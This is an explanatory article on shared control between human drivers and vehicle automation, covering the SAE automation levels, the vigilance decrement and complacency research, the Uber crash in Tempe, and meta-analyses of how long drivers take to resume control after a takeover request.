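# Shared control between human drivers and automation: monitoring, takeover and the division of the driving task

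## What the driver of a partly automated car has to do

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on some roads while the person in the driver's seat remains responsible. The driver has to watch the car drive and step in within seconds when it gets something wrong. This job hardly existed in motoring before, but researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, encountered much the same job decades earlier in aircraft cockpits. They disagree about what to do with it in cars. Some want to make the watching safer, with earlier warnings or cameras that check the driver's eyes. Others would rather have the driver and the car split the work differently or steer together.

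Suppose a driver on a motorway switches the system on at 108 km/h. For an hour, the car keeps its lane and its distance from the traffic ahead, and the driver hardly needs to steer or use the pedals. Then the car in front changes lanes, revealing a broken-down van in the road ahead. The system does not detect the van, so it gives no audible or visual warning and the car keeps its speed. In 2024, Ford cars running the company's BlueCruise system struck stationary vehicles in two fatal crashes.

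The driver must see the van, realize that the car is not slowing for it, decide whether to brake or swerve, and do it competently in the few seconds that remain. Over the previous hour, the driver has practiced only watching the road.

### Three layers of driving

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three layers, which standards bodies still use. The strategic layer covers choices about the trip, such as where to go, when to leave and which route to take. The tactical layer, below it, covers the choice of manoeuvres. *Dynamic driving task (DDT) (updated)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, lists lane choice, overtaking and judging whether a gap is big enough as examples, with a time scale of seconds. The operational layer covers handling the car on a scale of milliseconds, such as making small steering movements to stay in lane or braking as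 a hazard emerges.

A driver handles these layers more or less at once. Dario Salvucci, in *Modeling Driver Behavior* (2006), describes driving as a changing set of basic tasks that the driver has to interleave. Someone passing a lorry, for example, has to steer, judge the speed of the car behind and remember that the exit is two kilometres off. Work on one layer can also help with another. A driver has to look where the car is going in order to steer, and can see the brake lights ahead in the same glance.

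Engineers call the lower two layers together the "dynamic driving task". The standard list has six items: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals. Partial automation takes over the first two items and a limited share of the watching and responding. In the example, the car was responsible for holding its lane and speed, and the driver for finding the van.

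### Who watches the road

That list comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016 or as the source of the "SAE levels". The April 2021 edition is still current, but a revision is on the way. The British standards catalogue lists the technically equivalent international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the successor under the title *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* and gives August 2023 as the start of work.

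The levels of driving automation run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a typically skilled person could. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls speed. At Levels 4 and 5 it must be able to bring itself to a safe stop without help, so the people inside are passengers. The problems with shared control arise at Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to watch the road throughout and handle whatever the car misses. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does the whole dynamic driving task, including watching the road, as long as it stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers built it for. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.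 The two levels differ in who watches the road, not in how well the car steers, and SAE International warns against reading the level numbers as a ranking of merit or technical sophistication.

The standard uses a fire alarm to explain the difference between being receptive and monitoring. A person who hears the alarm and leaves the building only has to be receptive to it, not monitor it. A Level 3 driver has to be receptive in this sense, while a Level 2 driver has to monitor, which means noticing trouble without waiting for an alarm. A driver who is monitoring can still glance away, as people do in ordinary cars to tune a radio or read a sign, but has to keep the glances short and choose when to take them.

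Manufacturers assign a system's level according to what they intend it to do; no test measures it. The driver's role is also defined by what is expected, not by what the driver actually does. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over, and someone using Level 1 cruise control who has stopped watching the road still counts as the driver. These rules are sensible for a vocabulary, but they mean that calling a car "Level 2" establishes what its driver should do without showing whether people can do it.

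### With a warning and without one

When a Level 3 car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. In an example from SAE International, a car whose radar sensor has failed issues the request, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds while the driver takes over. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when the system reaches its limit or the car reaches the hazard. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that issues its request 300 metres before the end of its operational design domain gives the driver a time budget of 10 seconds. The standard specifies only "at least several seconds", and experiments are needed to determine how many seconds people need.

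The missed van in the motorway example is instead a silent failure, an automation error that comes without warning, so the driver has to notice it. The standard would not class it as a system failure, because it reserves that term for malfunctions and excludes passing lapses of Level 1 and Level 2 systems that stem from the limits of their design. A system that misses a stationary van may be working as designed. The driver also cannot count on a signal when conditions become unsuitable. Level 3 systems must detect the limits of their operational design domain and stay within them, but the definition of Level 2 has no such requirement.

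For the van, the useful measure is time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap closes. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the van is standing 150 metres ahead, time to collision is 5 seconds. (If the van were still rolling at 20 metres per second, the gap would close at only 10 metres per second, and the driver would have 15 seconds.) Under hard braking, say 6 metres per second squared, the car needs v²/2a = 900/12 = 75 metres to stop. To stop behind the stationary van, the driver must therefore be braking hard by the time it is 75 metres away, which leaves only 2.5 of the 5 seconds for seeing, understanding, deciding and moving a foot to the brake.

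A silent failure therefore has a time to collision but no time budget, because the time budget is measured from a takeover request and the system never issues one. SAE International describes an intermediate case, in which a steering system's camera breaks down and the system shows a message on the console at the same moment as it switches itself off. The driver gets a signal, but the time budget is zero. Even a Level 3 driver has to respond to some events without an alert, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, on the assumption that anyone in the driver's seat would feel it.

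### Trading, sharing and dividing

Partial automation is only one way for a person and a machine to control the same car. The basic terms for the alternatives come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which deals with remotely operated undersea vehicles. In traded control, the human and the machine do the same task at different times, while in shared control they do it at the same time. A third possibility is task division, in which each does a different part of the driving task according to its strengths.

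The differences are easiest to see in a single task, such as keeping a car in its lane through a long bend with a crosswind and patchy lane markings.

Under traded control, the car and the driver take turns steering. The car might steer through a bend, for example, until the lane markings end. The driver then steers until the markings return and hands control back to the car. This works only if each changeover happens in time and the driver knows it has happened.

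If the driver and the automation share the steering instead, both steer throughout. A motor turns the wheel gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver turns the same wheel, and the car follows the sum of the two forces. Engineers call this haptic shared control. When the automation misreads a faded line, the driver feels a tug in the wrong direction and can resist it.

Lane keeping involves two tasks, choosing a line and holding it, which can be divided between the driver and the machine. The driver works at the tactical layer, deciding for example to keep well to the left while passing a lorry, and the machine works at the operational layer, holding that line against the wind. Normally, neither has to hand its task over to the other.

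Real cars mix these arrangements. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, classify them one control at a time. A driver with a force-giving steering wheel and an ordinary accelerator shares the steering and controls the speed alone. If the same driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead, the steering stays shared and the speed becomes traded. A driver who steers while cruise control handles the speed has traded away a task if steering and speed count as two tasks, but has divided the task with the machine if driving counts as one. Level 2 is ambiguous in the same way. Its steering is traded control, with the driver standing by, but over the whole task it looks like a division in which the machine handles the car and the human watches for what the machine cannot detect. That division may not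 match the strengths of each.

Many writers call all of these "shared control", which makes the literature harder to read. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, searched an engineering database for the term and found 348 publications from 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 from 2000 to 2016, often with no definition or with conflicting ones. One early definition, by Sheridan himself, is closer to division because it covers a person who supervises the control of some variables and directly controls others. The 1978 distinction also circulates in two wordings. De Winter and colleagues quote a sentence that requires human and computer to work on the same task. Abbink and colleagues quote one that requires only that both be active at the same time, which would include division as well.

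Abbink and colleagues propose a narrower definition of shared control. Human and machine must act together in one continuous cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes traded control, in which the two take turns, and a buzzer that sounds when the car drifts out of its lane, which helps the driver perceive but leaves all the acting to the driver. It also excludes systems that stabilise a vehicle faster than any human could, because the driver could not do that job alone. The definition includes a steering wheel on which driver and motor both push, but not a Level 2 car that steers while its driver watches, though people often describe such a car as sharing control with its driver.

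Trading, sharing and dividing control each require something different of the driver, and people may not be able to do all of it. Trading, as Abbink and colleagues point out, works well when the machine can identify every situation that needs a human and alert the driver early enough to get back into the task. The driver can then safely attend to something else until an alarm sounds. Where the machine cannot do that, somebody has to watch it, and at Level 2 the driver does. Sharing keeps the driver's hands at work for the whole trip, which gives up much of the rest that people buy these systems for. Division gives the driver a permanent part of the driving, and its success depends on which part that is.

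## Why people watch a reliable machine badly

A Level 2 driver may miss a stationary van for three different reasons. After watching for a long time, people become less likely to detect a rare event, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. After months of uneventful trips, a driver may trust the car more than its reliability justifies and check it too little, which is called overreliance or complacency. Or the driver may lack situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters around the car, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People often call all three "inattention", but they need different remedies. For example, a coffee stop may help a tired driver, but it won't help one who feels alert and trusts the car too much to check it.

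### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) describes the test he devised. A pointer like a clock hand moved in regular steps around a plain white background and occasionally made a double jump. The observer's only task was to report the double jumps for two hours. Detection fell by about a tenth in the first half hour, then declined more slowly until the end.

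Other laboratories found the same pattern of decline at different detection rates. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces three curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection falls from about 85 percent to 75 percent, while the other two begin near 70 percent and end just above 50. These are group averages, and individual watchers rarely follow such a smooth curve.

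Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for carmakers because they rely heavily on telling Level 2 drivers to stay attentive.

Observers can detect fewer signals during a watch because they become more reluctant to report them, even if they can still distinguish them equally well. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, from the criterion, which is how sure the observer wants to be before reporting a signal. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where the hit rate H is the share of signals reported, the false alarm rate F is the share of non-signals wrongly reported, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 85 to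 75 percent during a watch, and the false alarm rate falls from 5 to 2.4 percent. Sensitivity is about 2.7 at both times, so only the observer's criterion has changed.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether observers become less sensitive to signals or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. Reviews in the 1970s attributed most of the decline to a stricter criterion, but a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Klein and Feltmate raise a third possibility, that the observer stops paying attention for a while. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports no signals and raises no false alarms, which is statistically hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with poorer sensitivity. The difference matters in a car because better information about what the car has detected could help a driver who sees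 a van but waits to be sure, but not one who is looking at the passenger seat.

The clock is a crude model of motorway driving, because the view through a windscreen keeps changing and the driver has a personal stake in what happens. On the other hand, a dangerous silent failure may come once in months rather than thirty times an hour. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that laboratories create the decrement themselves by forcing people to watch something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues concede part of this, citing a study of people reading mammograms, where the stakes are high, that found no decline in sensitivity. But they also cite studies of automated driving in which drivers got worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions.

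### Boredom, depletion and drifting thoughts

The two old explanations for the decline contradict each other. According to depletion theories, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it. According to underload theories, watching is so undemanding that the watcher gets bored and carries on mindlessly. Mind-wandering accounts add that the watcher's attention turns to their own thoughts rather than vanishing.

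Experimenters can test whether depleted attention or boredom causes the decline in performance by making the task harder. Extra demands should steepen the decline if watching drains attention, and flatten it if boredom is to blame. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reviews experiments that found steeper declines when people also had to hold locations in memory, which favours depletion. Sleep loss makes the effect of high demand worse. Yet other experiments found that people did worse on an easy monitoring task than on two tasks at once, and that a more varied or engaging task improved performance, which favours boredom.

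One possible resolution is that vigilance declines under both low and high mental load. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment that found a marked decline at low and high load and none at an intermediate level, though later studies have not always replicated this. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* reports that applying a weak electric current to the scalp reduced the decline only when the task was demanding. This would make sense if the declines under low and high load have different causes.

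Newer theories do not assume that attention gets used up. In the resource-control account, the amount of attention stays constant, but mind-wandering is the mind's default state and the control that keeps attention on the task weakens over time. In opportunity-cost models, the watcher continually, and mostly unconsciously, weighs the value of carrying on against that of whatever else the mind could be doing. The latest experiments fit these theories better than simple depletion. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarise two studies in which greater motivation and interest slowed both the decline in performance and the rise in mind-wandering and media use during the task. Interest should not have such a ready effect if attention were simply depleted. In an earlier experiment, however, rewards improved performance only briefly, and Lupiáñez and colleagues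 conclude that no single theory covers all the findings.

For a driver on a quiet motorway, underload and mind-wandering seem more relevant than exhaustion from hard mental work. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), a test-track experiment that recorded drivers' brain activity, gives some support to this, although Level 3 drivers do not have to watch the road. If opportunity-cost models are right, a phone within reach makes monitoring worse because it raises the value of doing something else.

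### A machine that fails at a steady rate

People can rely too much on automation even when they are not tired. The classic evidence is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges. The system missed some faults, which the participants had to catch themselves.

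*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes this set-up for 24 participants, who all knew that the system was imperfect. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the system caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent). For the others, it alternated between the two from block to block. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

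At first, both groups caught about the same share of the faults the automation missed. People with the alternating system were soon catching more than 80 percent of them, while people with the steady system caught far fewer. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but did not catch up. Average reliability was about 72 percent in both groups, so the difference came from how consistent it was. A system that always behaves the same way lets people form an opinion of it early and stop checking.

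Two further results suggest that high reliability alone does not make people monitor badly. Within the steady group, participants whose system caught 87.5 percent of faults did no worse than those whose system caught 56.25 percent. And in the 1993 experiments, when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently whatever the system's reliability. Overreliance in this sense therefore depends on how people divide their attention between monitoring and other tasks. A driver who only has to watch the automation mainly faces the vigilance decrement, but using a phone or having an absorbing conversation creates conditions closer to those in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency.

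Noticing a failure can make people pay attention again, at least for a while. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), drivers looked more at the road and had better situation awareness when the automation made errors than in error-free drives. The effect can start to fade quickly, at least when people supervise AI agents instead of cars. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who checked the agents' work caught more hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but a single correct result in between reduced the advantage.

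### Losing track of the road

Loss of situation awareness often results from the other two problems, because a driver who stops watching the road soon loses track of what is on it. It can also occur without them. A driver who has just looked up from the navigation screen may be fresh and properly sceptical of the car, but not know that a motorcycle has moved into the next lane. To measure awareness, experimenters can freeze a simulator without warning, blank the screen and ask the driver what was around the car.

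The driver also has to know what the car is doing. De Winter and colleagues describe mode errors, in which a person acts as if the system were in one state when it is in another, for example by leaving the steering to a lane-keeping function that has switched off. Even a driver who watches the road closely can make such errors, and they are more likely when the car has more functions and more automatic changes between them.

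### The higher the tree

Christopher Wickens and fellow psychologists named the "lumberjack effect", the idea that the more a machine does, the worse things go when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder. It concerns the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine takes over, rather than reliability, although people often use it to make a point about reliability. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) base their case on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation went with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but also with worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34) and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). These problems seemed to set in when the machine went from interpreting information to choosing what to do, and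 Level 2 steering is well past that point.

Most participants in the studies behind these averages were not professionals at work, and their tasks were simple. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea on licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with varying amounts of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and performance under failure did not get worse. In another paper, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so that results from one do not predict results in the other.

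Wickens and colleagues reply that the fault was a stuck valve in the plant, while the computer support kept working and so should have helped. This objection is serious because the hypothesis is about failures of the automation itself. They also object that the awareness test asked operators how important various readings were, not what the readings currently showed, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. But they accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

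Driving resembles the laboratory tasks more than control-room work does, because the supervisor is usually an amateur working alone with seconds to act. A driving-simulator study by Radlmayr and colleagues (2018), which de Winter and colleagues cite, fits the hypothesis. Drivers whose automation had always worked came closer to a collision before acting than those whose automation had worked half the time or those who had driven by hand throughout. They may have been waiting for the car to respond.

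### Bainbridge's argument

Many of these worries go back to a five-page paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human still leaves that human the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The argument can take this form:

1. Taking over requires manual skill, and manual skill fades without practice.
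2. Taking over requires knowledge of what the process is doing now, and that knowledge takes time to build up.
3. Nobody can keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
4. Nobody can check, in real time, a computer that decides faster and on more information than a person can.
5. Takeovers come when something is wrong, and so demand more skill than usual from a person who should have less to do than usual.

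Therefore automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone already in control could do.

The premises hold to different degrees in a car. A driver can regain knowledge of the current state more easily than operators in a chemical plant, who would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Most of what a driver needs to know is visible through the windows. But the driver may have only seconds to take it in, so this premise still holds on a smaller scale.

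Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" overstates the evidence on monitoring. It cites Mackworth for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than half an hour, but Mackworth's observers still caught most of the signals after two hours. His clock experiments support a weaker claim, that people will miss a substantial share of signals and miss more as time passes, which is still dangerous if each miss can kill someone.

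Premise 4 needs the most revision. A driver can see that the car is heading for a van without following the car's calculations, and some of the worst failures have involved objects that almost any attentive human would have recognised. It is harder to tell in time whether the car has detected them too. In the motorway example, the car approaches the van at 30 metres per second. If it normally brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it will begin 900/6 = 150 metres from the van. Until then, a car that has detected the van behaves exactly like one that has not. From that point, the driver has only 2.5 seconds to notice that the car has not begun braking and to start braking hard. A driver who always brakes earlier is safe but gets little use from the system.

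The claim that takeovers demand unusual skill fits some failures, such as loss of grip on ice. It fits the van example poorly, because stopping for a stationary vehicle in clear weather is ordinary driving if the driver is watching the road.

### Loss of manual skill

It is plausible that skill fades with automation use, but researchers have hardly tested this in drivers. According to de Winter and colleagues, this is because a proper test would need to follow two groups for a long time, one that keeps using automation and one that gives it up, and few people would agree to give it up.

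The best measurements of how skill fades without practice come from a 1958 laboratory study. Ammons and colleagues had 300 people practise keeping a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead, for either one hour or eight, and tested them again after breaks of between a day and two years. Those who had been away for a year or two began clearly below their old standard and recovered in about 15 minutes. A driver with years of practice has probably kept more skill than someone with eight hours of training, but 15 minutes is far longer than any takeover allows.

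The evidence from aviation that automation erodes manual skill is suggestive at best. In a 2016 simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, short-haul pilots outperformed long-haul pilots at manual flying, presumably because they land more often. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and the long-haul pilots may have had less manual practice to begin with. The evidence for cars comes mostly from interviews, in which some users of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, said they felt uneasy when they went back to a car without it. This does not show that they drove worse. Most people with Level 2 cars also still do much of their driving by hand, on streets where the system does not work or where they prefer not to use it. The case for skill loss would be stronger if automation covered nearly every trip, and for new drivers, who may never acquire the skill.

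### When fewer failures bring no gain

Even if people watch a better machine less carefully, the better machine may be safer overall. A simple model makes the condition explicit. Let λ be the number of times per kilometre that the driver needs to intervene, and m the chance that the driver misses such an occasion. If every miss does the same harm, then

harm per kilometre = λ × m.

An improved system leads to as many missed interventions as the old one when λ₂m₂ = λ₁m₁, where λ is the rate of needed interventions and m is the probability that the driver misses one. This happens, for example, if needed interventions become ten times rarer but the driver becomes ten times more likely to miss each one. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

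| Interventions needed | Chance of a miss | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 km | 1% | 1 per 100,000 km |
| 1 per 10,000 km | 1% | 1 per 1,000,000 km |
| 1 per 10,000 km | 10% | 1 per 100,000 km |
| 1 per 10,000 km | 20% | 1 per 50,000 km |
| 1 per 1,000,000 km | 100% | 1 per 1,000,000 km |

If the driver stays as attentive as before, the tenfold improvement cuts harm tenfold. If the driver's chance of missing a failure rises to 10 percent, the gain disappears, and at 20 percent the improved car is twice as dangerous as the old one. The driver can at worst miss every failure, so once failures are rare enough, as in the last row, the car is safer than the old one even with nobody watching. Systems are risky between these cases, when they are reliable enough for the driver's attention to lapse but still fail too often to be safe without it.

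The lumberjack hypothesis predicts that m rises with reliability but not by how much, so it can't show on its own whether making a given car more reliable would reduce the number of missed faults. In the steady group of Parasuraman and colleagues, m hardly depended on reliability. The more reliable system left people 2 faults to catch in each block and the less reliable one left 7, so at an equal chance of a miss, the better system led to about 70 percent fewer missed faults. But both systems failed every few minutes, so these results don't show what happens at one failure in 10,000 kilometres. A car that is safer than one with an older system is also not necessarily safer than one driven without automation.

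### Where drivers look on real roads

Cameras in drivers' own cars show where their attention goes, though not how often they would miss a hazard. Morando, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical motorway traffic. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time than in manual driving. Fewer of these glances were related to driving, such as mirror checks, and the most frequent and longest were downward or to the centre console. Of those downward and console glances, 22 percent lasted more than two seconds, in which time a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres.

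Drivers seem to disengage more the longer they use automation. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to a small group of volunteers. After a month with a Volvo system that steered and held the car's speed, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. This looks more like learned overreliance than the vigilance decrement, which develops within a single period of monitoring.

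A 2014 review by de Winter, Happee, Martens and Stanton found that automation can also improve situation awareness when drivers have a reason, or an instruction, to look for things around them. Drivers have attention to spare because they don't have to steer or work the pedals. The same review found that awareness got worse when they used that attention for something unrelated to driving.

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues at MIT concluded that the drivers they studied on real roads used Autopilot a great deal and still remained functionally vigilant, meaning able to step in when the situation required it. They recorded 21 Teslas over some 323,000 miles, with Autopilot on for about a third of those miles, and examined nearly 19,000 occasions on which the system disengaged. Nearly half of these involved what they called tricky situations.

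This is good evidence that overreliance is not inevitable, but tricky situations came about every ten miles, so λ in the model was high and drivers often saw that the car needed help. The participants were also owners of an unusual new car who had agreed to have cameras in it. Because the analysis began from disengagements, it could reveal little about hazards that a driver never noticed and that ended harmlessly. The findings are compatible with the longer glances that Morando and colleagues measured. A driver can take more long looks away from the road and still handle the frequent, familiar problems, while becoming more exposed to a rare one that arises during a long look.

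### A paid monitor in Tempe

Training people and paying them to watch may not solve the problem. Uber employed people to sit in its experimental automated cars, watch the road and intervene when needed. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, reconstructed the sequence in its 2019 report. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change upset its prediction of her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. An alert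 sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, so this was effectively a silent failure.

The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the collision. The operator spent roughly a third of the trip looking away from the road. The investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to slow down. They named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

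Overreliance fits this crash best of the three causes. The operator had driven the same loop dozens of times, and a phone was competing for attention, as the manual tasks did in the experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues. The operator lost situation awareness as a result of looking away. Nothing suggests that the operator had been trying to watch and grew tired. One crash cannot establish how often paid monitors fail, and other operators did intervene successfully, but it does show that a job description and a training course are not enough to ensure that an operator keeps watching.

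Uber's operators also had less support than the term "trained monitor" suggests. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings, so the operator got little of the feedback that had kept Mackworth's observers alert. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. De Winter and colleagues point out that airlines select their pilots, train them at length and have them work in pairs, and that pilots usually have far more time to react than drivers do.

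## How long it takes to take over after a warning

The operator in Tempe got an alert a fifth of a second before impact, far too late to respond. A Level 3 car is supposed to issue its request early enough for the driver to take over. Well over a hundred experiments have measured how long drivers take, with averages ranging from under one second to nearly twenty.

### From the signal to the first action

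Suppose a driver is reading messages on a phone when a tone sounds and a symbol lights up on the instrument panel. The driver has to notice and understand the warning, put the phone down, look up, and return their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They must also work out what the car cannot handle and whether anyone is in the next lane, then choose between braking and steering, and act.

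The early stages are quick. In a simulator experiment by Gold and Bengler (2014), drivers first looked at the road 0.7 to 0.9 seconds after the request, and their hands reached the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. The stages also overlap, and their order varies. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, studied takeovers on public roads in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, where a person in the back seat simulated the automation by driving with hidden controls. Drivers looked at the instrument panel, took hold of the wheel, switched the automation off and moved their feet to the pedals, but the order and timing differed between drivers.

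Understanding the scene is harder to time because it has no single visible sign. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors think aloud during takeovers in real traffic jams. Their comments showed that a driver has to assess the surroundings immediately and understand the reason for the request, neither of which a plain tone helps with.

Takeover time usually ends at the driver's first deliberate control action, which experimenters often define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. Some studies stop measuring earlier, when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the later point in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. They cite two studies in which the time people took to get physically ready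 hardly changed between situations, perhaps because it is largely reflex.

Even the later definition leaves out everything after the first action, such as completing a lane change, stopping the car or settling back into normal driving. *A method to assess safety implications during authority transitions in automated driving* criticises most earlier work for this omission and adds the braking time needed to finish the manoeuvre. Takeover time also doesn't measure whether the driver understood the situation before acting. Someone who brakes in alarm and checks the mirror afterwards will have a shorter takeover time than someone who checks first.

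### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest pooled analysis of takeover times. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants in all, nearly all of them in driving simulators, and uses 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

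Zhang and colleagues analysed these figures in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a phone, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect because the rest of the experiment stays the same. They then looked for correlations across all the studies, and finally fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of information.

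In comparisons within studies, a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover time, and using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds. A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on a fixed screen, added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. They were also about 1.4 seconds faster after a warning they could hear or feel than after one they could only see, although few studies tested this. Age made no consistent difference, even between drivers in their twenties and those around seventy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may react more slowly but also more cautiously, taking over promptly when a younger driver would wait.

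The model gives the effect of changing one condition at a time. Its baseline is an urgent takeover from Level 3, with an audible request, a visual task on a fixed device and no other traffic to consider. "Urgent" means a time budget of 8 seconds or less, or an instruction to react as fast as possible.

| Condition | Predicted mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
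| Device held in the hand | 2.71 s |
| No sound with the request | 2.66 s |
| Vibration added to the request | 1.80 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| Low urgency (15 s or more, or no collision risk) | 3.43 s |

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so its effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies the time by 1.26, and low urgency multiplies it by 1.59. From a baseline of 2.15 seconds, the predicted time for a driver holding a phone in a low-urgency situation is about 4.3 seconds (2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59).

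Handheld devices delayed takeover in all three analyses, but the size of the effect is less certain, with estimates of about half a second from the model and more than a full second from the direct comparisons. One reason for the delay is that drivers have to move their arms from the other activity to the controls, which took longer than perceiving and processing the request in an experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues.

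Tasks that only occupied the mind or the ears had no clear effect on average takeover times. A newer simulator experiment, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. Drivers had a conversation, did a memory task or had nothing to do, and then encountered either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the task did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. Neither task required drivers to look at or hold anything, so the results don't support letting them use their phones.

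### The drivers behind the average

If a carmaker allowed only the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, a large share of drivers would have too little time. Takeover times are skewed, with most people at the fast end and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes come mainly from those few, but their 520 data points are averages, which don't show individual slow responses. Many studies also left out participants who never reacted, which makes the averages too low.

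Some drivers can take much longer than average to take over. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, and their logarithms are normally distributed. This spread is realistic, since Liang and colleagues list a study in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. In the example, half the drivers would act within 2.7 seconds, but one in twenty would take more than 5.8 seconds, one in a hundred more than 8, and one in a thousand more than 11.5.

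The slowest takeovers may take even longer than these data suggest. A sleeping driver's takeover time doesn't come from the same distribution as that of a driver who is slow to put down a tablet, and data from alert volunteers can't show how often drivers fall asleep. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the mean was higher (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers by more. They decline to recommend a safe time budget based on their analysis.

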